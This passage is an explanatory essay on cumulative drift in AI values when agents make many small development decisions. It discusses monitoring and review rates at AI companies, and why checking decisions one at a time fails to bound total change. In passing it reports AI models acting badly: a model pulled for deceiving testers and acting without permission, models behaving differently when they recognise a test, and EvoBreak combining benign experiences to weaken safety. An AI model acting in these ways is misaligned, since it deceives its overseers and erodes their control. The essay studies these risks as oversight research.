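# Cumulative drift from many individually safe automated development decisions

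## How AI systems came to make development decisions

Cumulative drift is a change in an AI system's values that no one intended and that results from many separate decisions about how to build it. The idea matters more than it did a few years ago because AI systems now make a fair number of those decisions. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their day, have models write training code, run experiments, score answers and interpret results, all of which involve judgement. A natural rule would let an AI system make a decision alone if people can undo it, a reviewer can check it and it has little influence on the next model's values. But many decisions that each pass this rule might together change those values substantially.

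A *development decision* is any choice made in building an AI system, such as which data to keep, how to word a grading rubric or which saved version of a partly trained model to continue from. The *successor* is the AI system that a round of these decisions produces. When an earlier model from the same company makes some of the decisions, its habits can carry over to the successor through those choices, as well as through any training text it writes.

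### From raw text to a released model

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes the process in three broad steps: a developer builds a large computer, uses it to train a model on a very large body of data, and then applies further techniques to draw out what the model can do. In practice, the work falls into about six overlapping stages.

Developing a model starts with selecting data. Developers gather text and code from the web, books and other sources, and discard much of it. Someone has to set the cutoff for an automatic quality filter, decide whether to keep forum threads full of crude language, and choose how often to repeat scarce material such as worked mathematics.

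Pretraining comes next. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout that material, and each prediction error leads to a slight adjustment of its internal numbers, or weights. The small decisions at this stage look technical, such as how much code to include relative to prose or how fast to shrink the adjustments. When the error jumps during a run, somebody chooses which saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) to return to and whether to skip the data that came just before the jump.

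A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question well. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good responses written by people or earlier models. Choosing these examples means deciding which of two acceptable replies to use and how many examples should show a refusal.

Reinforcement learning then replaces examples with scores. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests for programming tasks, and for open-ended questions it is often another model that compares the answer with a written rubric. Typical decisions include whether the rubric should ask for "a direct answer" or "a direct answer that states its uncertainty", and whether to drop a task the model already passes nearly every time.

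Evaluating the resulting model also involves deciding whether a failed item points to a fault in the model or in the test, which odd results warrant a second run, and which of several checkpoints goes forward. At release, developers set the model's standing instructions, the sensitivity of the filters that block dangerous requests, and the number of users who get access first. Those users' interactions with the model may then provide data for the next one.

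An experienced engineer could settle most of these choices defensibly in a minute or two, which makes them attractive to automate.

### What it means for a model to have values

A model's *values* are the stable tendencies that govern what it aims at and refuses, as far as behaviour and internal measurements reveal them. The term does not imply that the model feels or believes anything. If a model refuses to help forge a prescription however the user words the request, the refusal is evidence about its values. Rewording the request will show whether the model is only reacting to the word "forge".

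Developers can shape a model's values only indirectly, by choosing the data and scores that training uses to adjust its weights. When a conventional program refuses a request, a programmer can find the line of code that makes it refuse. A model's refusals come from billions of weights, set through what OpenAI calls a "less interpretable process" than design from scratch. Several companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, but these documents affect a model only through the examples, rubrics and tests that someone derives from them.

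Because of this indirectness, different tendencies can fit the same training equally well. For example, a grader that favours answers users find satisfying rewards a model both for being right and for agreeing with the user, and on many questions the two earn the same score. A tendency can also spread beyond the examples that produced it. Training on thousands of examples of brisk, unhedged programming advice may or may not make a model brisker about medicine. Developers find out by testing, but they can test only a sample of the situations in which the model will be used.

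Suppose a company wants its next model to answer medical questions more freely. It changes its written guidance, rewrites the rubric, adds examples and checks whether the successor behaves as intended. This change is deliberate, in that someone proposed it, someone can defend it, and the company knows what to look for.

Suppose nobody intends to make a model answer medical questions more freely. An engineer tightens a data filter to remove spam, and the filter also removes many cautious posts by nurses and patients. Someone removes a rubric's line about hedging because graders disagreed over how to apply it. An evaluator throws out eleven test questions as ambiguous, and most of them are about dosage. The next model answers medical questions more freely. Each step had a sound reason unrelated to medicine, and no one in the company could say who made the change.

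The second case is cumulative drift, which differs from the first in that nobody chose the outcome. Size and harm don't distinguish the two, since a deliberate change can be far larger and a model may drift toward better behaviour. If one engineer or one model had steered all three steps toward freer medical answers on purpose, the result would be a deliberate change made in stages, although it might look the same from outside. Any measurement of drift also needs a stated starting point, because a successor that differs little from last month's model may differ a good deal from last year's.

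### How much of the work AI now does

People used to make nearly all of these decisions themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the change at the company, which makes the Claude models. Until 2023 its staff wrote code and documents much as staff at any technology company did. From 2023 they used chatbots to write short snippets, which they copied into their own files. From 2025 they had coding agents, which are programs in which a model works through a task by itself, editing files and, before long, running the code. Agents now also hand hours of work to other agents. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

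Anthropic regards that figure as conservative, because its attribution method misses some of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. But the figure counts lines of code, and Anthropic concedes that its other headline figure, an eightfold rise since 2024 in code merged per engineer per day, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Line counts are also a rough guide to development decisions, since a line that tidies a log file counts as much as one that sets a data filter's cutoff.

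In another incident from the same account, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer assigned the problem to Claude, giving it some text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting after another, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The work would normally take two or three days. The engineer set the goal, but Claude decided which settings to test, in what order, and when the evidence was good enough.

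Anthropic has also tried to measure this kind of judgement. Its researchers took 129 moments from real working sessions when a human researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. The selection favours the models, because all of those human choices had room for improvement. On a second set of 127 moments when the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude therefore still falls well short of good researchers at their best, at least according to a Claude judge.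 The article also describes daily research as "largely a chain of these next-step decisions", which may matter more than the percentages because drift could arise in such a chain.

Agents have already run one such chain almost from end to end. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, they studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent of the gap over 800 cumulative hours. Humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

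In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a broader figure. It proposes metrics for tracking automation, including an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI trends, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy with no human in the loop. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. It worked at the level of close collaboration with people or higher on more than 90 percent of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any measured area.

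Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including workplace messages on Slack. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The 26 percent figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate of a share that is rising steeply.

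According to the same release, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000, and that a second system passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. Most of the billion decisions were presumably minor operations, such as opening a file or starting a job, and the figure does not separate out those that affect a successor. If only one in a thousand did, there would still have been a million development decisions that month.

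OpenAI describes a similar shift in different units. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system to which people can delegate clearly specified research, including work that would take an experienced researcher several days, while they direct it. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The agents still needed a good deal of help. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In a sizeable minority, agents did half a day's work or more, including all the small choices such work involves, without any intervention.

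People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company classifies its agents' output by phase of research, and high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of it. But most of the small decisions that could contribute to drift come in other phases, when agents build code and datasets, run training and tests, and analyze experiments, so agents can take over most of these decisions even if people still make every large one.

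The companies themselves reported all of these figures. The nearest thing to an outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR published it on 5 November after about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers who remain in control, and saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

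Outsiders cannot easily verify this either. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. In a reply that ETV Bharat reprinted in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also relayed METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

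Self-reported figures may be too high or too low. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that its staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. METR also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The same caution applies to recent informal polls in which Anthropic staff estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unassisted. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the company's public risk report of August understated the acceleration at the time. The exact share of automated work is uncertain, but there is no serious dispute that it is large and growing.

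Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Models may therefore both write changes and be the first to inspect them. The company considers it possible that the rare misalignment of present models, meaning their occasional departures from what their developers intend, could compound as models build their successors. It also considers it possible that well-aligned models would find solutions that people have missed. Neither outcome requires anyone to make a reckless choice. Even if each of thousands of development decisions is acceptable alone, the successor they produce may not be.

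## Three tests for a single decision: can it be undone, can it be checked, how much does it move values

A company with thousands of agents needs a rule for which development decisions they may make on their own. The simplest kind of rule is a *decision-level criterion*, which allows or forbids automating a decision based on that decision alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends something similar for agents doing any kind of work. Because people cannot approve every action in an agent's long chain of actions, its tenth principle calls for human decisions at defined points, depending on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. For agents that build a successor, the natural equivalent has three tests: whether people can undo the decision, whether a reviewer can check it, and how far it can move the successor's values.

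The following example is invented. A company takes a pretrained model through post-training, meaning the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and checkpoint selection that come after pretraining. Over six weeks its agents make 1,000 development decisions without asking anyone. Among them, the agents:

- remove near-duplicate documents, defined as those that overlap by more than 90 percent with another document in the training data;
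- reword a line in a grader's rubric from "respects what the user wants" to "does what the user asked", because graders applied the old wording inconsistently;
- drop a refusal test whose result changes from run to run on the same model;
- raise the share of long conversations in the training data from 10 to 15 percent;
- continue from the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score, 0.4 points ahead of the runner-up;
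- replace 2,000 human-written demonstrations with 2,000 that an earlier model wrote, which are cheaper and contain fewer slips.

### Undoing a decision

A decision is *reversible* if people can undo its effects with acceptable effort when they want to. Technical reversibility only requires that the old state still exists, including the earlier checkpoint, data, code and settings. Most software decisions meet this requirement as long as someone keeps copies. Practical reversibility also requires that someone notices the problem while little depends on the change.

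In the case of the reworded rubric, anyone could restore the old line from the version history in seconds. But suppose a reviewer sees the problem three weeks later. By then, reinforcement learning has used the new wording to score many answers, agents have chosen a checkpoint from that run, and the model at that checkpoint has written training examples. Restoring the line would change none of this. The company would have to either return to the old checkpoint and redo several hundred later decisions, or accept the result.

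Measuring practical reversibility therefore requires two quantities. One is the effort C(t) needed to undo a decision t days after an agent made it, including redoing any work that depends on it. The other is the delay T before anyone notices a fault. A decision passes if C(T) is below a limit the company set in advance. To estimate the effort, staff could run rollback drills in which they pick past decisions at random, undo them on a copy of the system, and record the computing and staff time used. To estimate the delay, someone could plant harmless faults and time how long the faults go unreported. If nobody ever reports them, a saved checkpoint is of little use, because staff would be unlikely to know they needed to restore it.

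OpenAI reversed something much larger when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and would push ahead on tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to start new reinforcement learning runs from the same base model. The company could go back because testers noticed the problem before release and it still had the base model.

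Going back is harder once a flawed model has helped to build other things. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on training guidelines that OpenAI published that month, developers should be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, so that they can remove the effects if necessary. Without such a record, the 2,000 model-written demonstrations in the example become harder to undo each time agents derive another dataset from them.

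### Checking a decision

A decision is *checkable* if a reviewer can reliably tell from the available evidence whether it was correct. How often this is possible depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike. *Crisp tasks*, such as proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. *Fuzzy tasks*, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree.

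A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. It is hard to specify exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise one at a glance. What Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are a more serious problem, because human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted despite a lack of evidence. Physicists abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Asking another physicist of the time for a second opinion would probably not have helped, because he would have shared the assumption.

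Tasks that seem to have a clear success or failure often involve judgement. In automated red teaming, an agent tries to make a model misbehave, and it must decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model. Anyone could fix this in seconds, but a reviewer might not look for it because a human researcher would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

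A reviewer's approval is also weaker evidence than it appears. Training on human feedback makes a model's work more likely to look right to human judges. This mostly improves the work when the judges are reliable, but if they are systematically wrong, the model can learn to meet their mistaken standard, and the remaining errors are ones people miss. A high approval rate may therefore mean either that the decisions are good or that reviewers cannot recognize the bad ones.

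The company could measure checkability better by giving reviewers a mixture of sound and faulty decisions, then counting the faults they catch and the sound decisions they wrongly reject. Agreement among reviewers doesn't show that they are right, since they can all make the same mistake. Known answers are scarce for fuzzy tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources. Specialists can supply answers for tasks that are easy for them to judge but hard for non-specialists. Researchers can also use completed projects whose results appeared after the agent's training data ends.

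### How far a decision moves values

*Leverage over values* is how far a single decision can move the successor's values. The most direct way to measure it is to train two successors that differ only in that decision, one with the old rubric line and one with the new, and give both the same battery of tests. If V(a) and V(b) are the test results after options a and b, the leverage is the distance between them. For a decision with several options, it is the largest distance between any two results.

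Training is partly random, so this distance should be compared with the variation between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Suppose the two successors refuse 91.0 and 90.6 percent of a set of dangerous requests, and retraining with a different seed typically shifts the figure by half a point. Chance alone could then explain the 0.4-point difference. The rubric is unlikely to have caused a shift of several points, but a real shift of a few tenths could easily go undetected.

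The result also depends on what the battery contains, because no battery covers every situation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes evidence from fixed evaluations of known failures, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Fixed evaluations allow comparison between generations, but a model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. In one OpenAI study, models with high rates of "metagaming" (reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. This is mildly encouraging for measuring leverage, which depends more on comparisons between models than on absolute scores.

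The larger obstacle is that measuring all 1,000 decisions this way would take about 1,000 extra training runs. A company would have to use smaller models, shorter runs or a sample from each type of decision, and estimate the rest. A leverage score would therefore usually be a judgement about a type of decision.

### Scoring the six decisions

These scores are also illustrative. They assume that the company keeps its old data and checkpoints.

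| Decision | Can people undo it? | Can a reviewer check it? | Leverage over values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove near-duplicate documents | Yes, though it means retraining | Yes: overlap is countable | Probably low | Passes |
| Reword the grader's rubric | Easily before training uses it, at rising cost afterwards | Partly: consistency is crisp, the meaning is fuzzy | Low to moderate | Doubtful |
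| Drop the noisy refusal test | Yes, though models released meanwhile need retesting | Partly: noise is crisp, the test's worth is fuzzy | None directly | Doubtful |
| Change the share of long conversations | Yes, though it means retraining | Mostly, for performance | Probably low | Passes |
| Choose the checkpoint by benchmark score | Yes, until much work builds on it | Yes for the score, less so for the choice of score | No more than the difference between the candidates | Passes if the candidates behave alike |
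| Use model-written demonstrations | Only with good records of later uses | Individually yes, as a set hardly | Possibly high | Fails |

The rubric edit is doubtful because the easy check covers only part of what changed. A reviewer can confirm that graders now agree more often, but will find it much harder to foresee how "does what the user asked" will affect answers when a user asks for something unwise. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) describes how a rubric edit can preserve performance on the validation benchmark while shifting the judge's preferences in another domain.

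Dropping the refusal test shows that the definition of leverage needs to specify whether indirect effects count. A test used only for evaluation changes no weights, so removing it has no direct effect on values. But without it, a later decision to weaken refusals may go unnoticed. If leverage counts only direct effects, dropping the test passes easily. If it includes effects through later decisions, someone has to predict those effects. The wider definition seems better for tests and monitors, because their purpose is to influence later decisions.

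Of the six decisions, choosing a checkpoint is the one whose effect on values is easiest to measure, because the candidates already exist and the company can compare them without training anything new. If they behave alike, the choice has little effect on the model's values, and an agent can safely take the highest scorer. If the leading candidate scores 0.4 points higher on programming but is noticeably more willing to mislead users, a person should make the decision.

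The long conversations pass less clearly than the table suggests, since they might contain more cases in which a persistent user gets his way. The model-written demonstrations fail mainly because there are so many of them. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with any single one, even if all 2,000 faintly showed a habit of the earlier model, such as agreeing too readily. This result also depends on what counts as one decision, because an agent that replaced fifty demonstrations at a time might pass every time.

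### The case for judging decisions singly

People can review very little of the work in automated AI development. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates from Anthropic's disclosures that people there review about 0.0001 percent of agent activity or less. OpenAI's comparable disclosures imply that its monitors escalate between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of agents' internal coding sessions for review. Those figures cover all kinds of activity, most of which needs no review, but with so little human review available, much depends on choosing the right cases.

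In the invented cycle, spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 decisions would take about 167 hours. If the three tests flagged only 60 decisions for human review, that would take ten hours, and the reviewer would have time to think about each one. Reviewing only those decisions may also be safer than nominally reviewing all of them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers faced with too much AI output must either rubber-stamp it or pass the review to more agents.

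The argument is stronger if leverage is very unequal. Suppose ten of the 1,000 decisions produced nine-tenths of the movement in the successor's values. Reviewing those ten would deal with most of the problem with one percent of the effort of reviewing all 1,000. But a company would have to establish that leverage is that concentrated and that someone can recognise the ten in advance. Reviewing only those ten would also leave open what the other 990 do together.

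A decision-level rule can also give each reserved decision an owner. If the product lead must approve any change to the refusal tests, there is someone to question when refusals weaken. OpenAI's September guidelines apply this idea to whole training runs. IT之家 reports that, under the guidelines, the senior managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this should count in their performance reviews. This benefit depends on keeping the reserved list short, because an owner who signs hundreds of approvals a day would add little.

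A rule that applies before a decision takes effect can prevent a bad change, which measuring the finished successor can only detect. OpenAI has a rule of this kind for security. Teams that receive an alert about a likely critical violation have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Nobody has to prove harm first. A similar rule for development decisions would hold back any change whose leverage nobody could estimate.

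Finally, a company can write such a rule down, and an auditor can test whether staff followed it. The auditor could draw fifty decisions from the log, score them independently and compare the results. Agents must not be able to alter this log. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's recommendation to keep agents' transcripts in tamper-proof form, for instance in write-once storage. Audits would also show where a rule is too strict. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, which requires a record of their performance.

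A company can trust its agents with some decisions and not others. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses deferring to AI systems on some tasks while people keep control of others, and predicts that this partial deference will matter well before anyone defers to AI systems on everything.

### Decisions that people reserve for themselves now

Companies already reserve some decisions, mostly large ones, for people. Pistillo and colleagues use the term "authorization" for the final approval of major steps that would do serious damage or be hard to undo if they were mistaken. Their examples include starting a costly pretraining run, deploying a model and weakening the oversight of agents. According to public sources, senior people such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees still make these decisions. The definition nearly combines the tests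 for reversibility and leverage, but it counts serious harm of every kind, not only changes in values.

Several written rules divide this authority at OpenAI. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside users.

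OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, reach further back into training. They hold that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review it, and each could veto the run. OpenAI has begun to apply the guidelines, which it calls initial and which cover only reinforcement learning. In October three US agencies, including the standards body NIST, issued voluntary practices with a similar provision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, under these practices, organisations should start or resume a training run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

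The largest reserved decision is whether to let AI systems develop their successors without people. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites an interview in which Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, called letting AI systems train themselves "the biggest decision yet". According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI believes that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe, and that proceeding should depend on human control and informed democratic choices.

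People also make many smaller decisions themselves, though no formal rule requires it. *Atria Dawn* (2026) examines the development of one agentic model through 769 task records from 56 participants. Agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. These were habits on one project, and they could change as agents improve or deadlines tighten.

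In the invented cycle, the formal rules would put a person in charge of starting the reinforcement learning run and releasing the successor. Most of the 1,000 decisions in between would not need human sign-off. OpenAI's guidelines come closest to covering them, because they call for manual as well as automated review of training datasets and for adjusting graders to penalise cheating. A reviewer following them might well question the model-written demonstrations. The new rubric wording, the missing refusal test and the 0.4-point checkpoint choice could all reach the final safety review without anyone having questioned them.

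## Why a series of acceptable decisions can have an unacceptable result

Suppose the company in the invented cycle tightens its rule. It gives the model-written demonstrations to a person to decide. After a closer look it passes the two doubtful cases: the rubric edit because trial runs show no shift larger than chance, and the dropped refusal test because removing it changes no weights. Every decision that agents make alone has now passed all three tests. A manager might conclude that the successor is safe by reasoning like this:

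1. Every decision in the series is reversible, checkable and low in leverage over values.
2. If every decision in a series has these properties, the series as a whole has them too.
3. So the series as a whole is reversible, checkable and low in leverage, and agents can safely run it alone.

The first premise may well be true. The second assumes that if each part is acceptable, the whole is too, which is sometimes true but often isn't. For example, someone can make forty purchases that are each affordable and end up with a credit card bill they can't pay.

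*SafetyDrift* (2026) defines this kind of failure for agents working on a task. A sequence of actions shows safety drift if each action is safe given its immediate context, but the sequence as a whole violates a safety property. Reading an internal document and sending an email are each safe, but an agent that reads a document containing credentials and then sends an email may have leaked them. A monitor that judges one step at a time can catch the leak when it checks the email if the context includes the fact that the agent has just read credentials. *SafetyDrift* claims that such monitors fundamentally cannot detect drift, but this is true only of monitors that keep no record of earlier steps. A decision-level criterion has this limitation by design, because it looks at each decision alone.

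*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists the same difficulty among its open problems. Safety properties verified for individual updates may not hold when the updates combine, especially if a system's memories, parameters, permissions and evaluators all change together. This is a reason to doubt the second premise, but it doesn't refute it. Refuting it requires looking at the three tests, and the premise fails differently for each.

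### Undoing the series

As with the reworded rubric line, how hard a decision is to undo depends on what comes afterwards, which nobody knows at the time of approval. By week six, agents have tuned the share of long conversations, the rubric and the choice of checkpoint on models trained without the near-duplicate documents. Restoring the documents now means redoing that work or keeping settings chosen for different data. Each decision was easy to undo on the day it was made, but later decisions made the earlier ones hard to undo.

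Errors can also spread through such dependencies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that write reusable skills and store them in a library. If an agent's test of a new skill is flawed, a faulty skill can enter the library and influence the skills the agent writes next, which may amplify the original error. Deleting the faulty skill would leave the later ones in place.

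The company could still reverse the whole series by returning to the original checkpoint, but it would lose all six weeks of work. Nobody considered that loss when approving changes that would each take an hour to undo.

Someone also has to want to reverse the drift and know which decisions to undo. When software breaks, engineers often find the faulty change by testing the version halfway through the history, then the version halfway through the half that contains the fault, and so on. Ten tests are enough to find one bad change among 1,000. But if 1,000 decisions contributed equally to a shift in the successor's values, no single change is at fault, and undoing any one of them would remove only a thousandth of the shift.

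### Checks that pass one at a time

The dropped refusal test and the new rubric wording show how two correct checks can miss a problem. Suppose the test has sixty prompts in which a user asks for dangerous information "for a friend". In week two, an agent drops the test, and a reviewer confirms that its results are noisy and that dropping it doesn't change the model's weights. In week four, another agent changes the rubric line to "does what the user asked". A reviewer confirms that graders now agree more often and that scores on the remaining tests, which no longer include the refusal test, haven't changed.

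Both reviewers are right. But training on the new rubric makes the model more willing to help the supposed friend, and only the dropped test, though noisy, would have shown this. If the rubric had changed first, the test result would have fallen and someone would have asked why. The two decisions are therefore safer in that order, but scoring each one separately cannot reflect this because the scores are the same in either order.

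Reviewers could also check pairs of decisions. A series of 1,000 decisions contains 499,500 pairs, and checking them at ten minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, compared with 167 hours for the single decisions. Most pairs are unrelated, so a record of which decisions involve the same test or dataset would greatly shorten the list, though keeping that record already means looking at the process as a whole.

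There is some evidence that individually harmless pieces can cause harm in combination. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own experience, describes EvoBreak, a method that collects complementary, benign experiences that weaken an agent's safety boundary when they are active together. This shows that such combinations exist, but EvoBreak uses stored experiences rather than training decisions. Because it combines them deliberately, it also provides little evidence of how often such combinations would arise by accident.

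### Small shifts in the same direction

In the simplest case, many decisions with small effects add up to a large change. Suppose each of the 1,000 decisions lowers the share of dangerous requests that the successor model refuses by 0.02 percentage points. Comparing two models would almost never reveal the effect of one decision, because the refusal rate varies by half a point between random seeds. But if the effects add up, the refusal rate falls by 20 points, from 91 percent to 71 percent.

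*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly calculates that losing 1 percent of safety compliance per generation, too little for monitoring of any one generation to flag, compounds to a loss of about 40 percent after 50 generations. Its claim that this arithmetic "applies universally" is too strong, because the calculation assumes that every generation loses compliance and none recovers it. The paper also cites work on an "alignment tipping process", in which the damage looks manageable until it passes a threshold and then becomes severe. If successors behave this way, the size of early shifts is a poor guide to the size of later ones.

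Shifts of this kind occur without an attacker. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* reports that accumulated experience of benign tasks can bias later agents toward acting when they should refuse. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that SEAgent, an agent that works through a computer's screen, had its rate of unsafe completions on the RiOSWorld benchmark rise from 39.5 to 55.3 percent. These figures measure the total change, so they don't show whether it came in many small steps or a few large ones.

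The size of an acceptable shift may change during the series. *Layered Mutability* (2026) points out that a self-modifying system's priorities may drift while it gains the ability to act on them. A company might tolerate a slight readiness to exceed instructions in a chatbot but regret it in a successor that administers servers.

### When step-by-step approval does guarantee the result

Defenders of the decision-level rule can rightly reply that checking every step is sometimes enough to guarantee an acceptable overall result. If every entry in a ledger debits one account and credits another by the same amount, the books will balance after a million entries, without anyone having to check them all together.

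This is proof by induction. Let M₀ be the starting model, Mₙ the model after n decisions, and P some property. If M₀ has P and every permitted decision preserves P, then Mₙ has P for every n. A property that every permitted decision preserves is an *invariant*. The manager's second premise is true for invariants.

The leverage test preserves nothing of this kind. It requires each model to be close to the one before, so that the distance d(Mᵢ₋₁, Mᵢ) is at most some tolerance ε. All that follows about the whole series is

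d(M₀, Mₙ) ≤ nε.

With a tolerance of half a point per decision, the bound on the total shift after 1,000 decisions is 500 points, which rules out nothing on a 100-point scale. To guarantee a total shift of at most five points, the company would have to limit the shift from each decision to 0.005 points, a hundredth of the variation between random seeds. The actual shift may be far smaller than the bound, but approving each step does not ensure that.

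The condition "within five points of M₀" could serve as an invariant if someone checked it after every decision. Because the check compares each model with a fixed baseline, it covers all the changes since the start. This makes it a process-level criterion, even though it runs one decision at a time.

How much protection induction offers therefore depends on which properties a company can preserve exactly. It can do this for many properties of the systems around a model, because each change either keeps the property or breaks it. For example, a computer can confirm that a test set is identical to last month's, that no training document comes from an excluded source, and that the release program still requires a person's signature.

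A safeguard can become less effective even if it stays exactly the same. For example, a company might freeze the weights of a filter that blocks dangerous answers. If the successor model begins to phrase its answers differently, more dangerous answers may get through.

Behaviour is harder to guarantee. With randomness switched off, the company could require the successor to refuse all 500 stored requests and check this after each change, but the guarantee would cover only those 500. The company wants something like "refuses to help forge a prescription however the user words the request", and nobody can list all the wordings. Training also adjusts many weights at once, so a decision about programming examples may also change medical refusals.

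*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* points out that PowerPlay, a method of continual improvement, preserves a system's ability to solve tasks it has already solved but does not necessarily preserve its safety constraints. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, nobody yet knows whether a self-improving loop can preserve any safety property from cycle to cycle when people have no say in its goals, feedback, updates or actions. For now, exact guarantees mostly cover the machinery, while a model's values change within tolerances.

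### Quinn's self-torturer

Philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), Warren Quinn imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the man cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may try out any settings he likes before the dial returns to its previous position. He can then stay there or advance by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

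Every week the offer looks good, because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. But settings far enough apart do feel different. If he always accepts, he ends up with $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0. His preferences are circular. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Standard theories of rational choice rule out such preferences, and Quinn concluded that the theories need revising, because the man's wishes seem ordinary.

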